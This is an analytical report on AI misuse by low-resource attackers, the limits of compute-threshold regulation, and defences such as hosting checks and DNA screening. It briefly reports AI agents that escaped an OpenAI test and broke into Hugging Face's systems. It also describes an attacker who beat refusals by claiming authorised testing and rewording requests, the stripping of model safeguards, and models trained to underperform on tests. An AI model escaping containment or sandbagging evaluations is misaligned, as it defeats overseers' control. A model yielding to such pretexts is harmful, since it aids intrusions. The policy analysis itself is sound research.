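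The FBI considers beginners more dangerous than Talos does, partly because Talos published its study in August, before attacks with Artex and Cairn were widely known. An agent that can adjust its own plan may overcome some of the problems that defeated the FortiGate attacker. The RAND team's novice trials also became outdated once agents replaced chatbots.

These tools are also conspicuous. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that autonomous attacks create a lot of suspicious activity, which may make them easier to detect. For now, the tools probably suit criminals better than spies, because a thief who needs only an hour to copy a customer database may not care about being noticed, but a spy who wants to stay in a network for a year will.

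None of the eight cases comes near $1 billion in known losses or 50 deaths or serious injuries, so they all belong to the lower tier of harm. At that tier, they are still evidence against the assumption that only well-resourced actors can cause serious harm, because one or a few people with little money or limited skill reached hundreds of organisations.

### Deaths linked to AI and deaths caused by it

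Tech Against Terrorism, which tested 27 models with terrorist requests, also tracks real plots and attacks. In a July 2026 announcement carried by the German crime prevention congress Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), it reported more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. They cover violent extremism and mass violence as well as terrorism, so some of the attackers may have had no political aim.

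AI did not necessarily cause those deaths. To show that AI caused a death, an investigator would have to show that the victim would have survived if the attacker had not used it. Suppose a man who already has a gun asks a chatbot when a shop is busiest and then kills six people there. A tracker could reasonably link all six deaths to AI, since the chatbot helped with planning. But if he could have found the same answer with a search engine or by watching the shop, he might have killed as many people without the chatbot.

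*Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) examines three cases involving AI. In January 2025, a man who had used AI in his planning died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas. In May, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, used AI to write a manifesto and prepare for a stabbing at a school. In June, a man arrested for throwing a home-made bomb onto subway tracks in New York said AI had helped him make it. Wells found no public case in which AI had provided abilities that would have been hard to get elsewhere, and thought at least two of the three cases might not count as terrorism.

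Wells was writing ten months before the tracker's announcement, and later cases may differ. He also expected the number of cases to rise as people increasingly ask chatbots things they once typed into search engines. If half the population uses a chatbot for everyday questions, roughly half of all attackers may do so too, even if it never helps them carry out an attack.

Comparing AI with search engines could also miss some of its influence. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he considered his girlfriend. Police arrested him at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. A chatbot that encourages a wavering attacker might cause a death without supplying any useful information. Hadley, Tech Against Terrorism's director, thinks such small nudges add up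 over a long conversation. That is plausible but even harder to prove than technical help, because nobody can observe what the attacker would have done without the conversation.

Organised criminals appear to have taken up AI much faster than terrorists. Wells says AI has already made it easier to commit crimes involving fraud, images of child sexual abuse and faked pornography. These are mostly lower-tier harms, and police records rarely show how many of the crimes would have happened without AI.

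### Why private use leaves little trace

The best evidence about AI misuse comes from companies that run closed models, because they can read their users' requests. Anthropic relied on this access both to study 832 accounts and to discover the espionage campaign. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no company has a record of the requests. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes six sources of evidence about AI and hacking, and finds that providers' logs are the clearest but contain nothing about models that attackers host themselves.

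The frequent appearance of Claude in published cases is poor evidence for the model assumption, because attacks that use closed models may be more likely to be detected. Suppose 100 attackers use a closed model and another 100 run an open-weight model privately. If the closed model's developer catches 30% of its attackers and investigators identify 3% of the others, a dataset will contain 30 attacks with closed models and three with open-weight ones, even though equal numbers of attackers used each. Claude's frequent appearance may also reflect Anthropic's willingness to publish.

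The other sources of evidence have gaps too. Investigators who examine a victim's computers after an attack may not be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote a command. *AI Hacking Incidents* names the model in only 119 of its 289 attacks. Many attacks never reach an investigator, and the US Department of Justice has estimated that victims report only 15% of cybercrime. Criminals' online forums are full of uninformed opinions and poor products, and skilled attackers rarely discuss their methods there.

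Investigators also learn most from careless attackers. Amazon could study the FortiGate attacker in detail because the files were on an open server, and Talos relied on logs that other attackers had left behind. More capable attackers are presumably better at hiding their break-ins and use of AI. The published record may therefore overstate the share of AI-aided attacks that unskilled people carry out, even though it understates their use of open-weight models.

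Tighter safeguards could make the record more misleading. If a developer blocks more hacking requests, some attackers will give up while others move to open-weight models. In either case, the developer would see less misuse and ban fewer accounts, and it couldn't tell from its own logs whether the attackers had stopped or continued elsewhere.

A developer's ability to see misuse doesn't guarantee that anyone will prevent it. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* mentions a shooting that the attacker allegedly planned with ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety team had recommended telling local police about the potential threat, but the company didn't.

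### Has the predicted disaster happened?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some people warned of severe consequences if criminals got a model like it. By autumn, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considered about as capable as Mythos at hacking. Lambert argued that little had changed in the month or more since GLM-5.3's release. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He expected that there would have been more attacks, but that they would have accelerated existing trends rather than created a new level of danger.

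After many readers objected, Lambert (2026) returned to the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October. Some critics had told him that nobody in AI safety had predicted a true disaster. He replied by quoting the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written more cautiously that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", which Lambert thought more reasonable. None of these quotations includes a date or an amount of damage, so it is hard to say whether events have refuted them.

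Lambert still largely stood by the argument, but he had new doubts and was nervous about it. So many critical software flaws were disclosed in October that people called it "Black October", and firms that respond to cyberattacks were struggling to keep up. Lambert stressed that he was not a cybersecurity expert, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the whole software industry has to change how it works.

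While Lambert was writing, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. A confirmed loss of that size would exceed the $1 billion threshold, but Lambert cites no evidence that the thieves used AI, and he notes that the industry already had a long history of large thefts.

A large incident that follows the release of a powerful AI model may be unrelated to it. In November, a series of outages disrupted Microsoft, several American banks and air traffic across the United States, beginning around the time of the FBI's alert about Artex. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking the outages to Artex, and investigators traced several of them to technical faults. In the same week, hackers put malicious code on about 178 well-known websites, apparently without using AI.

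People who deal with attacks every day are more worried than Lambert. Sam Rubin, who helps lead the threat intelligence unit at the security company Palo Alto Networks, told Sabin that open-weight models combined with tools like Artex and Cairn were "really hitting organizations hard". Hultquist said that some firms were turning away victims because they had no staff left to help them. These firms have a reason to emphasise the danger because they sell protection, but marketing doesn't easily explain why they would turn away paying customers.

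Figures on software flaws offer some support to both sides. The French technology site Clubic reported that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. But attackers are known to exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, which supports Lambert's view that finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm.

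But VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed roughly constant, so the number exploited has roughly doubled along with the total. Google found a similar increase in attacks on flaws that had no fix yet, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026. Neither figure measures damage, since one flaw in a popular product can matter more than hundreds in obscure ones.

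Lambert also thinks that open-weight models help to balance attack and defence, and a case from July supports this. AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with a closed model, but its safeguards blocked the work, so they used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* calls this ironic, because people had expected attackers to use open-weight models and defenders to use closed ones. One case can't show which side gains more overall, but policymakers considering restrictions on open-weight models would have to take into account what defenders would lose.

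The biggest weakness in Lambert's argument is his comparison between April and the autumn. When GLM-5.3 appeared, selected defenders had already been using Mythos Preview to find flaws for about four months. An open-weight Mythos in April would have reached attackers before any of that work had started. The absence of a disaster after GLM-5.3 may mean that such models are less dangerous than people feared, or that the delay gave defenders time to prepare. If the delay helped, the same evidence would support the spread assumption, which holds that controls on frontier developers can delay dangerous abilities long enough to matter.

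## Can compute thresholds catch the models that low-resource attackers use?

Laws on frontier developers can slow the spread of a dangerous ability only if they cover the models that have it. The European, Californian and New York laws determine which models they cover mainly by training compute, but a low-resource attacker chooses a model by what it costs to run. A rough formula shows how often the laws cover the models such attackers choose.

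### Counting the operations

A model learns from text split into tokens. For each token it makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. If *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens, the training compute *C* is roughly:

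*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but it sends each token through only some of its parts, which together hold 37 billion. It learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The EU's threshold is three times higher than that, and California's is thirty times higher. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the EU's threshold, but most of those operations never took place. Hooker (2024) complained in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that policies did not specify how to count models built this way.

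Applying the formula to figures that developers have published gives these results for five open-weight models:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 2023 | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10²² | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
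| Falcon 180B, 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |

Only the largest exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and none exceeds California's. A model at the upper limit for home hardware, with 30 billion parameters, would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold, nearly four times as many as DeepSeek-V3, so small models will almost always stay below it. Large open-weight models may fall on either side, and their total parameter count isn't enough to determine which. For example, GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, but that figure alone doesn't show how many operations its training took.

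Regulators mostly have to rely on developers to report these figures accurately. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check them. Small errors matter little, though. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, report that fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model, usually adds about 1% to the total and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of. Even 14% more would have left DeepSeek-V3 far below the threshold.

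### How a fixed line loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute, for example by using cleaner data or a better design. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that once took *C*₀ operations takes *C*₀ / 3ᵗ after *t* years, and a tenfold fall takes log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. At that rate, an ability that took exactly 10²⁵ operations in August 2024, when the AI Act came into force, would take about 8 × 10²³ in December 2026, roughly the amount used to train Llama 3 8B.

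The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls at an uncertain rate that differs between fields. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a tenfold drop every two and a half years. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of training further. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

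The compute used in the biggest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so more and more models cross any fixed threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10²⁶. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold could therefore end up covering scores of models that nobody considers advanced any more, while models below it gain the abilities that originally justified it.

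Distillation speeds this up. A developer trains a small "student" model on answers written by a stronger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in this and similar ways can save up to about ten times the training compute. A student trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations might then match a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵, although only the second would exceed the EU's threshold. They recommend that regulators allow for the saving when they calculate a model's training compute. But a regulator can do that only if it knows which teacher the developer used, and a developer that copied a rival's model without permission has good reason not to disclose it.

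Using more compute when a model runs can also make up for less compute in training. A model can attempt a problem hundreds of times and keep the best answer, or reason at length before replying. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer than the most efficient amount usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. On that estimate, a model trained with 10²³ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁵.

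Replacing some training with extra computing on each task suits some attackers better than others, because the user pays for that computing every time. If an email costs a tenth of a cent to generate, a thousandfold increase brings it to $1. A criminal trying to steal one company's payments can easily afford that, but one writing to a million people would have to pay $1 million. The largest savings in training are in mathematics and programming, probably because a computer can check which of many attempts worked. It can do the same for hacking, but not for growing a virus.

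*Beyond Training* adds that much of an agent's ability may come from the software around the model, which a count of training operations does not include. Artex and Cairn are software of this kind.

### What Puri measured

In a study published in January 2026, Puri set out to show how much an attacker could do with models far below the legal thresholds. Puri used a public leaderboard on Hugging Face with scores for more than 5,000 open-weight language models on six tests. The tests covered skills such as following instructions, mathematics and graduate-level science. For a range of average scores, Puri took the models that had reached each score by a given date and found the size that separated the smallest quarter from the rest. For an average of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. The trend was similar on each individual test.

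These results are older than the publication date suggests. Puri looked up many of the web sources in May 2025, so the year in question probably ran from 2024 to 2025. The best model on the leaderboard scored only 52%. Puri also concedes that developers may have tuned models to score well on such tests without making them more useful.

Training compute also depends on how much text a model learns from. By the formula, a model a tenth as large that learns from ten times as much text takes just as many operations to train. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that models with a given score came to need much less compute to run, but weaker evidence of how far their training compute had fallen below the thresholds.

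Puri then simulated four campaigns, three of them scaled to a particular real case:

| Campaign | Basis | Work for the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | Scam against the network company Ubiquiti in 2015, which lost over $46 million | About ten emails to each of 1,000 employees in two weeks |
| Disinformation | Network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit | About 65,000 posts in two weeks |
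| Faked nude images | DeepNude, an app released in 2019 | About 100,000 images |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Common telephone scams | Live conversation, with each reply ready in a second or two |

For each campaign, Puri measured the processing and memory speed needed to generate one piece of text, speech or imagery, then multiplied by the number of pieces. The simulation randomly varied the size of the language models, from 2 to 30 billion parameters, and the length of the messages. Puri then widened the range of results tenfold in both directions to allow for missing steps and more efficient software. A single older data-centre chip or an Apple desktop computer could handle much of the range for every campaign. All the models were below the EU's compute threshold.

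The simulation covers how the material is produced but not whether anyone believes it. In the email fraud, the attacker already controls the company accounts that send the messages, and gaining that control might be the hardest part in reality. Puri relies on other people's experiments for the effect on victims, and these vary in value. In two of them, people recognised faces and voices faked by small models only about 60% of the time. In a third, open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as persuasive on politics as many larger ones.

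The evidence on phishing is less direct because it comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model. Puri extends it to small models because several of them later overtook Claude 3.5 on a website where users vote for the chatbot answers they prefer. A model can win those votes without being good at phishing.

All four campaigns also belong to the lower tier of harm. Ubiquiti's loss was under 5% of California's $1 billion damage threshold. The simulation is therefore strong evidence that compute thresholds miss the models used for low-cost fraud, but it doesn't test whether they are set at the right level for weapons that could kill many people.

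### Why limits on computing power hit researchers first

One response would be to ration computing power so that nobody could run such campaigns without permission. Puri compared the campaigns with five ordinary jobs and reported that every job needed more computing power than any campaign. If so, any limit tight enough to stop the fraudsters would also stop much legitimate work.

The study's own figures don't fully support this. At two operations per parameter per token, the disinformation campaign takes between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Puri's estimate for transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre is at most 10¹⁴, a hundred times less than the smallest version of the campaign. The estimate for screening a company's email for phishing is at most 10¹⁵, but it seems to contain an error. If a thousand employees each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens, the total is 10 million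 tokens, not the 800,000 in the paper. Correcting that raises the estimate to about 10¹⁶, which only equals the smallest version of the campaign.

The comparison is more accurate for research. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins took an estimated 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations, somewhat more than the disinformation campaign, and training a standard system for recommending adverts took ten times as many. These figures are enough to support Puri's practical point, because a limit that stopped the campaign would also stop a routine biology experiment. Even the largest version of the campaign uses less than a ten-millionth of the EU's training threshold.

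### The case for watching the biggest developers

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds while agreeing that compute is a crude measure of danger. More training usually lowers a model's error rate, which usually makes the model more capable and therefore riskier, but none of these relationships is exact. They argue that regulators should use compute only as a first filter. Compute is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. A developer also can't easily reduce it without making the model worse, at least with the methods available at the time.

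Under their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the regulator and test the model, and the results determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this with US pollution rules, under which officials check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they begin a full risk assessment. The AI Act works similarly, since a developer whose model is over the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk.

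Later testing can clear a harmless model that exceeds the compute threshold, but a dangerous model below the threshold can go undetected because nobody has to test it. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous, but answer that most AI rules, including criminal law, shouldn't depend on compute at all. That is reasonable for punishing a fraudster, but it doesn't help anyone find out in advance what a low-compute model can do.

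Pilz and colleagues offer a better reason to concentrate on the biggest developers, which is that watching them gives early warning of the abilities individuals will eventually have. They treat a model's performance as depending on how much money was spent training it. As chips and methods improve, the same money buys more performance, so poorer developers can reach existing abilities and the richest can reach new ones. In their example, a large company is the first to train a model with some dangerous ability, a medium-sized company can do so later, and eventually an individual can.

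Recent hacking history fits this well, since selected defenders had Mythos Preview for about four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Pilz and colleagues expected the advantage to be temporary, writing that oversight of large developers addresses the worst risks "at least for a time" and that society has to use that time to prepare.

How long the warning lasts depends on who can get an AI system's weights as well as on the price of training. In the simplest version of the model, people can use only what they train themselves, so an individual has to wait until training is cheap. If a company or a thief releases the weights, the individual needs only enough money to run the system. Pilz and colleagues discuss both possibilities and warn that a developer may not notice a dangerous ability until the public has the system.

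Compute thresholds may give no warning of abilities that never needed a large model. DeepNude was a variant of a small image program, and one experiment that Puri cites cloned voices using models with under 10 million parameters. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. That is a thousandth of even the special reporting threshold for biological models in President Biden's order. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could help somebody design a weapon.

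Some abilities also have a ceiling. Once a scam email is good enough to fool a clerk, a better model can't improve it much, so small models catch up with large ones and the leading models no longer provide early warning. The early-warning argument is strong for hacking and general scientific help, where the best models are still pulling ahead, but weak for fraud and faked images.

### What the critics would change

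Hooker concluded that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence is that small models increasingly outperform large ones. Llama 3 8B, for instance, easily outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But thresholds are set in operations, not parameters, and by the formula Falcon took only about five times as much compute. A fivefold reduction in the seven months between the two releases is still large.

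Her other objections don't depend on size. Two models trained with the same compute fall in the same legal category even if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests. A product may combine several models that are each below the threshold. And no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

Hooker ran Cohere's research lab when she wrote this. Cohere develops language models, so it has an interest in what the rules cover, and its briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, relies on her essay. Her employment there doesn't determine whether her technical points are correct, and Heim and Koessler accept several of them. They object that she misdescribes the laws, which mostly use compute to decide who must report and test, not which safeguards a model ultimately needs. They are largely right, but their objection doesn't answer her point about capable models below the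 threshold.

Estimates differ on how much a model can gain from improvements that take little compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected techniques applied after the main training run to improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but not enough to let it skip several generations. They wrote this shortly before OpenAI released the first widely used model trained to reason at length, and later estimates by Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that they underestimated the effect of using more compute per answer.

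Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one that adjusts each year to cover a set percentage of the models released, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. Other researchers have suggested raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, according to Ansari. Either change would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a rising threshold is worse at catching the models that low-resource attackers use. As it follows the frontier upwards, it stops covering the level of ability that was at the frontier a year or two earlier, just as new open-weight models reach that level and become cheap to run.

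California commissioned a review of the same question before it passed SB 53. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) compared thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's abilities and its effect on the public. They concluded that a threshold should match its purpose, so a rule against misuse should be based on what a model can do. They would not use training compute alone, and if regulators use it at all, they would prefer it to be a first screen that is easy to apply. On that point they are closer to Heim and Koessler than to Hooker.

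They also advised against general measures of company size, because small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential and possibly risky models. SB 53 includes a revenue test anyway, so a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations can still avoid the law's main duties if its revenue is too low.

### Lower lines, capability tests or both?

Lowering the compute threshold to catch small models would be impractical. Phi-2, one of the models whose computing needs Puri measured, took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, so the EU would have to lower its threshold by a factor of more than 400 to cover it. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10²⁵ operations at about $7 million in 2024. At that price, training Phi-2 would cost around $16,000, and a law that covered it would also cover many university departments. The law also wouldn't remove the copies of Phi-2 that people already have.

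A capability threshold handles hacking better than a compute threshold, because GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox would matter just as much if the model had taken a tenth of the compute to train. But testing for capability is expensive. Epoch AI spent $100,000 or more on the Firefox research. At that rate, testing all 5,000 models in Puri's sample as thoroughly would cost at least $500 million, nearly all of it spent on models that can't hack anything. Puri adds that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the official tests.

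A mixed approach makes more sense, because it uses easily measured signs to decide where to spend money on tests. Besides compute, these signs could include high scores on public tests, training on a stronger model's outputs, or a very large number of users, and any one of them should be enough to trigger testing. The AI Act comes closest to this. Its criteria for models below the compute threshold include test results, the size of the training data and the number of users, and an independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that was missed. DeepSeek-V3 could have come under the rules this way.

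For open-weight models, the timing of the test matters as much as the choice of threshold. A company that runs a closed model can add safeguards after a bad test result. Once a model's weights are public, people who have copies can keep using and sharing them, even if a regulator orders the developer to take down the download page. Tests must therefore come before release, but the regulator may not know that a model below the compute threshold exists until release day.

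No mixture of this kind will do much about fraud. Puri points out that the script for a telephone scam can look much like one for an honest sales call. The dangerous ability is writing a convincing message, and a threshold based on that ability would cover nearly every language model in use.

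## Which defences work against attackers with few resources?

A compute or capability threshold determines which models get extra attention, but stopping an attacker requires other controls. These can apply to a model's developer, the release of its weights, the companies that host it, physical materials, the target, or recovery after an attack. In the invoice fraud, for example, the developer could make its chatbot refuse to imitate a supplier, and a hosting company could close the fraudster's account. The building firm could phone suppliers before changing their bank details, and the bank could reverse the payment.

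| Control acts on | Attackers and models affected | Cost to legitimate users | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Users of that developer's closed models | Refused requests, identity checks, sudden loss of access | Mixed; persistent hackers often get round refusals |
| Release of weights | Everyone who wants that model, until its weights are public | Researchers and defenders have to wait | Developers can delay a release, but the effect on harm is unknown |
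| Hosting services | People who want a large open-weight model but lack the hardware | Less privacy | Hardly any |
| Materials | People who have to buy DNA or other controlled goods, whatever model they use | Checks and delays for laboratories | Indirect |
| Target | Nearly all attackers and models | Staff time and money | Good for common attacks |
| Recovery | All attackers and models | Money for spare capacity | Indirect |

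### Refusing requests and withdrawing models

The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and ban the people who make them, but hackers often get round refusals by claiming to have permission. Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Researchers at OALABS obtained his files from a hijacked computer he had used to launch the attacks. His prompts were vague and showed little skill, but he told the models he was doing an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of the usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and carried on.

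A professional tester and a criminal can send the same request, so the developer has to find out who is asking. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic has merged its programmes for vetted defenders into three tiers of access. Vetting lets a developer refuse everyone else more firmly, but a school's only IT technician may not have time to apply. Refusals probably do less harm in biology, because far fewer people have an innocent reason to ask how to grow a dangerous virus.

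In June 2026 the US government went much further. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity* that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, the latest versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning. The withdrawal was temporary, and in November Anthropic put a newer version, Fable 5.2, on general sale.

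Withdrawing a model cuts off every attacker who was using it, rich or poor, but it also cuts off defenders. Attackers can still turn to other models. Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 in the same month that Fable was withdrawn, so a hacker who lost access to Fable could switch to it. An article in Lawfare argues that government control of releases is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer when the standards are unknown and the legal authority is contested, because the process is arbitrary. It is hard to tell whether the June order prevented any attacks, but it immediately took the model away from defenders.

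### Holding back the weights

Two months later Z.ai itself delayed a release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Meanwhile, only selected security partners could use the model while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence.

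The two-week delay did little for the safeguards, since Anthropic's testers later got past them in most attempts. It was more useful as time for repairs, but was much shorter than the roughly four months that selected defenders had with Mythos Preview. Z.ai had also been looking for flaws before the announcement. By its own count, its models had found more than 2,400, some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

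Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of a Brussels think tank, propose in *Beyond the Binary* that developers release models in stages, opening a model further only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. A developer might first let vetted partners use the model on its own servers, then the public, and publish the weights last. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, favour similar stages because a developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still controls the model.

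Training a model to refuse offers little protection. Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone with enough data and further training can undo any model's safeguards. At best, developers can make this laborious. A more promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In some experiments this greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and one version took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. But another attempt, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, was ineffective.

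Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because defenders need much of it too. A tiered system might therefore let a developer publish a strong general model that knows little about pathogens, but it could do little about a strong programming model except delay its release.

A delay applies only to developers who agree to it or whose government requires it. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary reviews had not so far covered open-source models, and that China's rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. A developer cannot keep an ability from attackers for long by withholding it if another developer is about to publish it.

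### Checks by hosting companies

Few attackers can run the largest open-weight models at home, so most would need a company that sells access to them. These companies could check who their customers are, look for misuse and close accounts, as developers of closed models already do. Casper and colleagues list identity checks and monitoring among the ways to manage open-weight models, though their paper deals with technical safeguards. At present, a customer may face no obstacle. When Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, no hosting company blocked the work.

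Websites that distribute model weights, such as Hugging Face, could also take down models altered for harmful purposes. Users have already shared thousands of text models with their safeguards removed. Taking a model down makes it harder to find, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using it.

Duties on hosting companies are unusually well suited to stopping low-resource attackers, because attackers who lack computing power need a host, while a state or a rich gang can buy its own machines. The duties would miss anyone content with a small model on a home computer, and anyone who found a host in a country without such rules. Hosts that now ignore what their customers write would also have to read some of it, which would reduce legitimate customers' privacy. Privacy is one reason firms choose open-weight models.

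The closest evidence comes from police action against services that criminals rent to one another. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that has shut down many of these services since 2024. Bumblebee, a service for installing malicious software, went down in May 2024 and was back by October. SystemBC returned within three months and DanaBot within six. But the security firm Proofpoint found that customers had to spend time rebuilding their methods, and that sellers became more careful about whom they dealt with. These disruptions presumably hurt beginners most, since they buy tools they can't build themselves. Hosting duties might also slow attackers down without stopping them for good.

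### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order DNA from a company. Before filling the order, the company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check that the customer has a good reason for ordering it. This screening works the same way whether the customer's instructions came from a frontier model, a small model or a textbook. The eight-week laboratory trial with novices left out the ordering step because the researchers supplied the materials.

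American rules on screening have been unsettled since 2025. President Biden's order of October 2023 led to a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. President Trump's order of May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Neither order required every company to screen every customer, which would probably take an act of Congress.

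A customer could evade screening by finding a company that doesn't screen, or by ordering short pieces from several companies and joining them. A state could make its own DNA, and an insider like the person behind the anthrax letters might not need to order anything. But joining pieces takes the kind of laboratory skill that novices lacked in the trial, so even imperfect screening makes the work harder for them.

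Aum Shinrikyo offers some indirect evidence, since its head of biology apparently avoided suppliers for fear that the police would trace an order. One case can't show how often this happens, and other mistakes would probably have ruined his work anyway. But supplier checks are a small burden on legitimate laboratories compared with the disruption of withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use, and attackers can't get around the checks by downloading something.

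### Buying time and using it

Every control on a model loses its effect as other developers catch up. Helen Toner, who studies AI policy, builds on this point in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They had proposed keeping dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and strengthening safeguards, which Toner argues can't work indefinitely. A government can find out who is building the most advanced models by watching a few huge computing clusters, but to stop a novice from attacking the power grid, it has to control a fixed level of AI capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year.

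Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that real nuclear controls have been costly but somewhat enforceable, because a bomb depends on enriched uranium. Once an AI model is on the internet, there is no comparable material to control.

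Toner calls the time between a frontier model gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use this time to prepare because they know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying a model's spread for a limited time, or by forecasting a dangerous ability earlier so that defensive work starts sooner. Toner's suggestions for using the time include helping infrastructure companies rework their security, building the best models into defensive software, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as a sketch because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

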